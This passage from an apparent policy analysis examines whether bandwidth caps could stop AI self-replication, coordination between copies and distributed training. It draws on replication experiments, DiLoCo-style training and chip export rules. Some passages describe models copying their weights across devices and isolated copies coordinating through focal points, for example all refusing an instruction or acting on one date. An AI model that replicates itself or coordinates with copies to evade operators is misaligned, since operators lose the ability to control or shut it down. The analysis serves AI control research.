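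Success on separate tasks does not show that a model could carry out the whole sequence. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert someone. AISI says it has seen these abilities improve only in controlled, simplified environments, and it considered models unlikely to succeed in the real world. But it based that judgement on models from 2025, and later models are considerably more capable.

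In newer experiments that tested the whole sequence, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, instructed several models to copy themselves to another computer, and some transferred both their weights and the software they needed to run. Futurism notes that the researchers had deliberately placed vulnerabilities in the network. O'Reilly thought the result might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

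Anthropic's October 2026 tests used much cheaper hardware. Nolan reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it slowly. In a separate test, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a program on one of them with the task of spreading to the rest. With GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the program set up a working model on all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic expects small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

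Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had designed the experiment to succeed. Anthropic launched the models with its own software, instructed them to spread, and used target machines that required no login. These are good reasons not to treat four successes in five trials as an estimate of the success rate on the open internet. But the tests do show that a model can carry out the remaining steps once someone has removed the security barriers.

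Anthropic did not show that a model could replicate through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and on weak hardware some steps could take days. But The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's concern that a network of models on household devices would have no central point where it could be shut off. Caps on links inside data centres would not affect models that spread this way. For the largest models, a shortage of suitable chips may be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, since few places outside data centres could run them.

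### How short a message can be

Communication complexity, a theory Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, deals with how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the data, no matter how much computing each does privately. One party can always send all its data to the other, which computes the answer and sends it back, so they never need to exchange more bits than one party's data plus the answer.

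Many problems need much less than this maximum. Suppose two AI systems each hold a 10 KB (80,000-bit) plan and want to check that the plans are the same. To be certain in every case, they may have to exchange about 80,000 bits. If they share random bits in advance and accept a tiny chance of error, exchanging about 20 bits is enough.

For example, suppose one system holds the string 101 and the other holds 111. Both look at the same random string, say 011, and count the 1s in their own string at the positions where the random string has a 1. The first system counts one and sends a single bit to report that its count is odd. The second counts two, which is even, so it can tell that the strings differ. If the random string were 101, both systems would count two and miss the difference. Each random string has a one in two chance of exposing a difference, however long the systems' strings are.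 After 20 random strings, two different plans would pass as identical about once in a million times.

The same 20 bits would be enough to check whether two 1 TB sets of weights are identical. Without a shared list of random bits, the systems would need only a few dozen more. But no similar method can send a terabyte of unknown weights in 20 bits.

Some joint problems do need long messages, which makes them hard in Yao's sense. Suppose two systems each have a list of the computers they can use and want to know whether any computer is on both lists. Even with randomness, the number of bits they must exchange grows roughly in proportion to the number of computers that could be on the lists. For a million possible computers, however, one system could send its complete list as a million yes-or-no bits. That is 125 KB, which takes an eighth of a second to send at 1 MB/s and is very little data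 compared with a gradient.

Choosing among options that both parties already know takes even less data. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 plans. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" if they do not directly affect payoffs, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified. How well short messages of this kind work depends more on whether the systems' interests align than on how much data they can send. If two systems gain by choosing the same plan, and gain equally whichever plan it is, the sender has no reason to lie and the receiver no reason to doubt the message. If their interests conflict, the receiver may ignore the message, and a faster link would not make it more credible.

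### Agreement without any message

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City without arranging it beforehand. Any place and time would work as long as both chose it, yet many students gave the same answer, noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. Each person picks it because they expect the other to.

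A strong focal point makes two systems much more likely to choose the same moment to act. If each chooses at random among 1,000 possible moments, they match once in 1,000 attempts on average. If each has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the same prominent moment, such as midnight on New Year's Eve, they match at least a quarter of the time. The same options may stand out to AI models trained on much the same text, even if different companies built them. Schelling's argument doesn't show how often this would happen.

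For larger groups, how well isolation protects depends on how many members a plan needs. Suppose that each of 100 systems independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the prominent option. The chance that all 100 do so is about one in 38,000, but on average 90 of them will. Isolation would therefore protect well against a plan that fails if a single member is missing, but only a little against one that needs a majority.

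Identical copies have the further advantage that they can make the same choice without communicating. A program with no randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so two copies with the same weights and instructions will choose alike even if neither has any information about the other. In practice, copies match less closely, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and copies working on different tasks receive different text. A copy can still use its own choice as a guide to what the others will choose.

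Coordination sometimes requires acting differently. The philosopher David Lewis described a telephone exchange that cut callers off after a fixed time. To reconnect, one person had to call back while the other waited, because if both called, each got a busy signal. Two identical copies of a model in identical situations cannot arrange this by reasoning alone. In Lewis's home town, the convention was that the original caller would ring again. Copies could also use any such difference between them, or each could toss a coin, which would succeed half the time on each attempt.

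Dividing up a large job is harder. If 100 isolated copies each pick one of 100 tasks at random, about 37 tasks will be left undone, while others will be done several times. Such duplication would lower λ in the growth equation. Isolation can therefore make a group of copies much less efficient at research without preventing them from all refusing an instruction or all acting on the same date. But if the operator numbers the copies, isolation loses much of its effect on research, because each copy can take the task with its own number.

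## Experiments on training models over slow links

Two copies of a model can act on the same date without communicating, but they can't pool what they have learned without exchanging data. The amount of data depends on the training method, and engineers have spent years reducing it, mainly to use chips in several places at once. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether a cap on data rates would stop large-scale training or only slow it.

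### Training and inference on a four-chip cluster

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether capping the speed of the link between computers could block training without affecting inference. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, supervised the project. A company that had promised to run existing models without training new ones could accept such a cap to prove that it was keeping its promise.

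The two researchers rented two nodes from Microsoft's cloud service, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. The link between the nodes could carry 12.5 GB/s. They trained two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and separately ran finished models that produced text, images and five-second videos. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes, though one of their plots shows closer to 1 GB/s. Text inference sent about 10 KB/s, at least 100,000 times less.

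All inference traffic stayed below 1 MB/s once the models had loaded, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that rate as a cap for their cluster. Image generation came closest, peaking at 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. A cluster that served images faster might need a higher cap.

The contrast between training and inference is probably smaller in real data centres. The training method in the test split each model across both nodes, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. The text model ran on a single node, so its internal states never crossed the link. Companies often spread one copy of a large model over dozens of chips in several nodes, and a cap between those nodes would obstruct inference too. To avoid this, a regulator would have to draw the boundary around each group of chips, and the cap would not prevent a group from training a model by itself.

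Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses. Their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where an average developer could falsify its reports. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, although a second alarm would go off once the total passed 2 GB in an hour. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA. Their result is good evidence that ordinary training and ordinary inference look very different on a network, but it provides little evidence about an operator who is trying to hide.

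### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

They did try one method that an evasive operator might use. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it as a way to train on groups of chips with poor connections between them (Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*). The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the training data.
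2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often hundreds, using its fast internal links.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the starting weights. They also carry over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which engineers call momentum.
5. Every site adopts the new weights and begins the next round.

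Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after a round of training it is 1.06 at one site and 1.02 at another. The average change is 0.04, so, ignoring momentum, both sites start the next round from 1.04. If a round has 500 steps, the sites exchange one number for that weight instead of 500. Douillard and colleagues found that training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training on a standard collection of web text, with 500 times less communication.

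The method loses efficiency because sites that train alone end up with different weights, and the average of two good sets of weights can be worse than either. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses experiments from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

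When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo at 500 steps per round, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Traffic between the nodes had been steady, but now it came in spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s with long gaps between them. Text inference sends only about 10 KB/s, so an alarm set at 1 MB/s easily caught the spikes.

They did not run DiLoCo with a hard cap, so this part of the test was about detection rather than prevention. At a cap of 1 MB/s, DiLoCo's 100 GB would take 28 hours to send. The ordinary run's 10 TB would take nearly four months at the cap, compared with about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. With DiLoCo, the delay would therefore be inconvenient rather than prohibitive, at least for a model this small.

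### Smaller and smoother exchanges

Sites can also avoid spikes in traffic. Douillard's group followed the original method with *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), in which the sites divide the weights into fragments, exchange one fragment at a time, and keep training while the data travels. This steadies the traffic, lowers its peak, and reduces the time chips spend waiting.

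*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) describes a further version that doesn't require sites to stay synchronised. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and sends back the merged result, so one broken or slow site doesn't hold up the rest. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the link speeds as 250 to 625 MB/s and reports that training went more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In separate quality tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

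In the team's simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed about 105 MB/s, compared with about 25 GB/s for conventional training. The lower figure is still a hundred times the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Google wanted to use spare chips in distant data centres and had no reason to reduce the bandwidth much further.

Getting down to 1 MB/s requires heavier compression, and rounding the numbers can provide only some of it. The Google team could send each correction as a 4-bit number with almost no harm, but at 2 bits the model's error on test data rose by 32 per cent. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses further, developed by Covenant AI, a company that trains models on other people's computers. Each site divides its corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each correction sent takes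 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send 4,096 full 32-bit numbers. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small corrections accumulate until they are large enough to send.

If that compression worked equally well in the DiLoCo run by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the 100 GB would shrink to roughly 1 GB. Sending that evenly over an hour and a half would take about 0.2 MB/s, too little to set off either of their alarms. But no one has tested the combination. Lidin and colleagues exchanged corrections every 30 steps, and heavy compression may do more harm after 500 steps, when the sites' copies of the model have drifted further apart.

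The cap is more effective for large models. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, each site would still have to send about 18 GB per exchange after the 146-fold compression, which takes five hours at 1 MB/s. In Covenant AI's system, every site also downloads the corrections from all the others. With 20 sites, the downloads would take about four days, while 500 steps at ten seconds each take less than an hour and a half, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time. An operator could shorten the exchanges by using fewer sites or by merging and recompressing the corrections on a central server, but no published run has shown that this works at this scale.

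### The largest models trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that train over the public internet. The companies can afford fast private cables. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches how a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, could share a 10-gigawatt training run, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. Community projects use ordinary connections, so they are a better test of what slow links allow.

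The table compares four of these projects with Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Operations are the calculations in a training run, roughly six per parameter for each token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The MMLU scores are from tests by Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Operations | MMLU score |
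|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 7 × 10²⁰ | none: stopped early |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and rounded the corrections to 8 bits. Its chips spent about 82 per cent of the time computing and the rest waiting for data. Nous Research, which developed Consilience 40B, says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the model was the largest distributed training run up to then by both model and dataset size, and that it will now turn from proving that the approach works to improving performance. Performance needed improving because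 the model's exam score was no better than guessing.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that a useful model can be trained over slow links. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and, according to Lidin and colleagues, could send data at 14 MB/s at most and receive it at 63 MB/s at most. They report that sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

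The 70 seconds seems too short for those speeds. The compression settings imply that each site sent about 2 GB a round, which would take more than two minutes at 14 MB/s. Receiving the other sites' corrections would take several minutes more. Either some links were faster than stated or part of the exchange overlapped with other work. If neither happened, the chips would have been computing less than 70 per cent of the time, which would still be enough to train a model.

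Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama-2-70B on MMLU after training on about half as much text, but lower on several other tests. This shows that a group with ordinary internet connections could roughly match a good 2023 model by early 2026. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links, because the two models were trained on different data.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers used about 700 times less computing to train it. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money, having intended only to show that the system worked. The developers divided each of three copies of the model among 16 single chips, which passed internal states to one another over links with median speeds of 107 MB/s for sending and 165 MB/s for receiving. Because no site has to hold the whole model, much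 cheaper machines can be used. Compression reduced each transfer of internal states from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, and training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. At the reported 9,000 tokens a second, however, the system would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-trained models used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released later, falls within the range on which that estimate was based. The computing used for internet-trained models had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates held, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that small developers can gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

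Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to training large models over the internet is the supply of chips rather than bandwidth. The network that trained Covenant-72B had about a three-hundredth of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centres. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power to complete a run of GPT-4's size in 100 days. A developer that already had the chips could do much better over the same links, so the gap between internet-trained and leading models doesn't measure how well a bandwidth cap works.

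### What a slow link would cost a determined developer

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, simulates a well-funded developer training a model in secret at many small sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the developer can take up to two years.

The simulation multiplies the raw computing by several efficiency factors. Drift between exchanges usually wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the computing, and compression wastes about 1 per cent. Averaging the work of many sites causes the largest loss, which can be well over half in the bigger runs. With 34 sites on ordinary broadband, the combined factor is roughly 0.93 × 0.99 × 0.40, so the computing is about 37 per cent as effective as it would be in one data centre.

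The next table gives the cheapest hardware in the simulation for a run of 10²⁵ useful operations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4.

| Link speed | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 37.5 MB/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 12.5 MB/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 3.75 MB/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 1.25 MB/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Costs rise gradually as the link slows to about 4 MB/s, and very steeply below that. At 1.25 MB/s, close to the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the developer pays 90 times as much as at 12.5 MB/s. Some of the extra money produces a better model, which is larger and better suited to the amount of training text, but most of it pays for idle chips. The simulation's figures imply that each site does only about 1 per cent as much computation as it would on the faster link. The developer would also have to hide more than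 49,000 chips instead of 544.

Rahman still thinks bandwidth caps would probably not work, because nobody could impose them on a secret developer. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford fast broadband, and slowing everyone's home internet to catch a few offenders would be politically unacceptable. His objection is strong for hidden sites but much weaker for a known data centre, where an inspector could fit a limiter to every cable. His simulation and the July 2026 test suggest that a cap of about 1 MB/s could make large-scale training very expensive where someone can enforce it, provided other measures stop developers from moving their chips elsewhere.

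The simulation's precise costs are less reliable than the overall pattern. Rahman based its efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 sites, and the largest runs in his paper extend them to models more than ten times the size and up to 250 times as many sites. He also assumed that the developer would have enough high-quality text. But Covenant-72B, which appeared after he first built the simulation, achieved far better compression than he had allowed for, so he may be underestimating what new methods can do.

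### Why reinforcement learning needs less traffic

All the runs over the internet described so far were pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

Most of the time goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. A chip writes an answer one token at a time and has to reread the model's weights from memory for each token, but it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Calculating the corrections therefore uses less chip time than producing the attempts, even though it takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward. Copies producing attempts exchange only text and updated weights, not gradients.

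The copies don't need the latest weights. In asynchronous training, sites use a version of the model that is typically two to five updates old, so they can keep producing attempts while new weights arrive. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest reinforcement-learning run over the internet up to the end of 2025. More than 800 nodes produced attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Because the company discarded groups of attempts whose scores were no use for training, the nodes producing attempts used four times as much computing as the nodes that trained the model.

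A 1 MB/s cap would still slow a run like this, because every site has to download the new weights. At two bytes per number, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB, which would take about 18 hours to download under the cap. Even if sites downloaded the weights only once every five updates, 300 updates would take at least six weeks. At 63 MB/s, the download speed available to Covenant AI's sites, the same 60 downloads would take about 17 hours in total.

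The operator could avoid much of this delay by sending only the weights that had changed, or by training a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. It could also use the occasional bursts that Sarbakysh and Moskvin would allow for loading models, since each update in reinforcement learning looks much like another load. An inspector would need more than a meter on the cable to tell the two apart, because doing so requires counting the loads or checking whether the weights had changed.

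The case for a cap is therefore stronger for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. A cap might prevent a company from building a large new model across many groups of chips, yet allow it to keep improving a model it already has. The company could train on one group with fast internal links and use all the others to produce attempts. Prime Intellect chose to run INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in one place, which suggests that slow links remain a nuisance even for reinforcement learning. But a developer under a cap would have a much stronger reason to tolerate them.

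### From one training run to an intelligence explosion

These experiments measure the time or cost of a single training run whose method and goal people have already chosen. An intelligence explosion would involve a long series of improvements, and training is only part of the work of making them. In the growth equation, slower training lowers the constant c, which delays every gain but doesn't change whether progress accelerates. None of the experiments measures λ, the exponent that determines how much extra researchers add, because the copies in a training run exchange corrections to their weights rather than research findings.

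Limiting communication could affect c less than it affects a single large training run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. AI researchers could run many of the remaining experiments inside one group of linked chips, where a cap on outside traffic has no effect. They might keep discovering better algorithms at nearly full speed while training of the largest models was delayed. Anyone who then lifted or evaded the cap could apply all those discoveries at once.

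A fixed cap would also become less effective as training methods improved. DiLoCo cut traffic 500-fold in 2023, and by 2026 Covenant AI was compressing the data in each exchange by a factor of 146, although it exchanged data more often. People made those advances, and if AI systems sped up research on algorithms in general, they would probably speed up this work too. A regulator would then have to keep lowering the cap, but could not go below roughly 1 MB/s for a large node without restricting ordinary inference, which leaves little room for reductions. Larger models would be harder to train under a given cap, because the amount of data in each exchange grows with the number of parameters.

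A more informative experiment would train the same model under hard bandwidth caps of 1, 10 and 100 MB/s, with the best compression available, and record how long each run took to reach the same performance. It should include reinforcement learning, because an AI system trying to improve itself would already have a working model to start from.

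## What happened when export rules capped the speed of chip links

For just over a year, the United States limited the link speed of the most powerful AI chips that companies could sell to China. The limit was meant to hold back China's military, and it was far higher than the speeds in the experiments on slow links. Still, it served as a natural experiment because it changed one condition and let outsiders observe how developers responded. The affected developers had money, skilled engineers and strong reasons to train the best models they could.

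### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia made for it

The Commerce Department's export-control agency set the limit in October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China a chip that met both of these conditions:

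- Its connections to other chips, apart from ordinary memory, could carry 600 GB/s or more in total.
- Its computing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

The 600 GB/s covered traffic in both directions, so a chip at the threshold could send 300 GB/s and receive 300 GB/s.

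Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling powerful chips to China by slowing their links. It developed the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100, to comply with the rule, as Export Compliance Daily reported. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the H800, Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia also reduced the chip's performance on 64-bit calculations, which matter much more for scientific simulation than for AI.

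The H800 remained very fast at the calculations that AI training uses. Zhao and colleagues report that their chips averaged 432 trillion operations a second during training, which was 43.7 per cent of the maximum for 16-bit numbers. That puts the maximum at about 988 trillion and the computing score at about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, so only the slower links kept the H800 outside the rule.

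### How DeepSeek trained on the slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the base for its later DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours and lasted less than two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024.

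V3's design saves computation but creates a lot of traffic. In most of its layers, the model has 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. As a result, V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token. But DeepSeek had to spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. At each of these layers, a token's internal state travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. This communication took about as long as the computation, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

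DeepSeek's main response to the cap was a schedule called DualPipe, which overlaps computation and communication. While a chip computes on one batch of text, it sends and receives data for another. If the two tasks take equally long, a perfect overlap halves the total time.

DeepSeek also restricted which experts a token could use. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, which would require eight transfers over the network. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. It sent the token's data to each server once, then used NVLink to pass it to the right chips inside. This halved the worst-case network transfer time. Forwarding the data inside the server added little delay, because even the slowed NVLink was about four times as fast as the network connection.

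Zhao and colleagues also shrank the data by sending internal states to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They kept the results at 16 bits for accuracy, so traffic for the round trip fell by a quarter. They also tried a compressed format of their own. It preserved accuracy well, but packing and unpacking the numbers could add 50 to 100 per cent to the overhead, so they left it out.

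Finally, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training, a common technique in which several chips share each large calculation and combine their partial results at every layer. The H800's NVLink was too slow to do this efficiently. Each chip then had to hold more data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Even at its reduced speed of 200 GB/s each way, NVLink was faster than the network between servers. To compensate for the slower NVLink, DeepSeek gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip, but each card could carry only 50 GB/s each way. Much of DeepSeek's effort therefore went into reducing traffic between servers, where the network would have been a bottleneck with full-speed H100s too.

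### What the slower links cost

DeepSeek did not compare its run with the same run on H100s, so there is only indirect, partial evidence of the cap's effect. According to its papers, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to handle communication. If faster links had freed all 20, each chip would have had 18 per cent more units for computing. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because a full-speed chip also has to move data between NVLink and the network. But the 18 per cent figure leaves out any better arrangement of the model that the slower links ruled out, and the time engineers spent writing low-level code to make the system work.

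The other 56 per cent of the chips' maximum speed was not all lost to the cap, because no large training run reaches the maximum. Each step of V3's training took about 20 seconds, for example, and chips spent about two of those waiting for their turn in the schedule. The percentage is also based on the chips' maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chips' speed.

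Link speed can matter more for inference. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast V3 could write an answer if each chip held one expert and communication were the only limit. At 50 GB/s, each exchange of data with the experts takes about 121 microseconds. Their schedule takes twice that long for each of V3's 61 layers, which adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second. A newer Nvidia system, with 72 chips linked at 900 GB/s in each direction, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second.

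The engineers point out that nobody has tested this figure, and it compares a network card with a newer product rather than an H800 with an H100. The figure still qualifies the finding that inference needs little bandwidth, because traffic inside a group of chips can determine how fast the model generates text. Slower generation would also delay reinforcement learning.

### Why the government dropped the limit

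The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from its criteria in October 2023. In the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), the agency said it had reviewed the controls using press reports and other open sources, public comments and intelligence, and had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In a press release, BIS attributed the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" to public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. DeepSeek published V3 more than a year later, so V3 played no part in the decision.

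Under the new rule, a computing score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, however slow its links. The H800 scored far above that, and officials expected the change to cover the A800 too. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which relates the computing score to the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. The agency wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily spoke of workarounds that "take certain chips and string them together".

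Stringing chips together works only if the links between them are fast enough. By treating the practice as a serious threat, BIS in effect accepted that keeping links below 600 GB/s had not prevented it. Instead of trying a much lower limit, the agency chose to control computing power directly. That decision is evidence that the 2022 threshold was too high for its purpose, but in explaining it, BIS did not address whether a far stricter limit would have worked.

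### Other explanations for DeepSeek's success

The cap was only one of several conditions that changed for Chinese developers, and some of the others made the cap easier to escape. The rule did not take back chips that Nvidia had already sold, including full-speed A100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect, partly because buyers in China could have used the time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. It also cited credible reports that Chinese companies bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. China's overall progress in AI after 2022 is therefore poor evidence about the effect of slow links.

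V3 is better evidence, because DeepSeek states which chips it used for the final run. However, the published chip-hours leave out earlier research, some of which could have run on other hardware. DeepSeek also had relatively few chips. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. A company with too few chips has reason to use them efficiently, however fast their links are.

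Skilled engineers might have found most of the same savings without a cap. V3's mixture-of-experts design greatly reduced computation but increased traffic, so it was hardly a response to slow links. The move to 8-bit numbers saved computation and memory as well as bandwidth. DualPipe reduces idle time even when there is little data to send, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The four-server limit would arguably have been more attractive on H100s, whose NVLink is nine times as fast as the network cards, compared with four times on the H800. Avoiding tensor parallelism is the only main design choice that clearly follows from the slower NVLink.

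DeepSeek's response also helped developers who were not under the cap. The company released its software for exchanging data between experts, so anyone with full-speed chips can use it. If a limit applies to only some developers, the methods they invent to cope with it may speed up everyone else.

### Why a mild cap says little about a severe one

The table compares the links in this case with the 1 MB/s cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

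| Link | Speed in each direction | Multiple of 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 450,000 |
| 2022 threshold, all of a chip's links together | 300 GB/s | 300,000 |
| H800 NVLink | 200 GB/s | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek's network, per chip | 50 GB/s | 50,000 |
| Proposed cap between nodes | 0.001 GB/s | 1 |

DeepSeek's main technique, overlapping computation with communication, becomes far less useful long before the bottom of this table. Suppose a piece of training needs one hour of each. Overlapping them cuts the total from two hours to one. If the links become ten times slower, communication takes ten hours, and overlapping cuts the total only from 11 hours to ten. If they become 100 times slower, it saves one hour out of 101.

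V3's published design allows a rough estimate of how long its training transfers would take at 1 MB/s. Each token's internal state is 7,168 numbers. Sending it to four servers at one byte per number and returning the results at two bytes per number moves about 86 KB. V3 has 58 layers with experts, so each token generates up to 5 MB of traffic between servers before the chips calculate any corrections to the weights. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens on 256 servers. With each server capped at 1 MB/s, the transfers would take about 9,000 years.

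No amount of tuning would have made that design work, and DeepSeek would have had to switch to a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. It never had to try this under the 2022 rule, so its success with V3 does not show how well a large developer could do it.

The cap also did not limit copying or coordination. Just one of DeepSeek's network links could transfer V3's weights, at two bytes per parameter, in 27 seconds.

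## Experiments on how much communication adds to a group of AI agents

The 2022 export rule slowed the links between chips, which mostly carry data within a single model. Agents that divide a job usually send each other text, and limiting that text matters only if it lets the group do something it otherwise couldn't. Researchers test this by comparing a team that exchanges messages with agents that work separately until someone collects their results. They often also test a single agent with the same total budget. That comparison is relevant to a ban on messages because an operator under a ban could give all its computing to one agent.

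### Teams and single agents with equal computing

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same throughout. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Teams in the main comparison had up to four agents. In some teams every agent could message every other, while in others a manager assigned the work and checked the results. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

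| Tasks | One agent | Separate agents | Team of equals | Team with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

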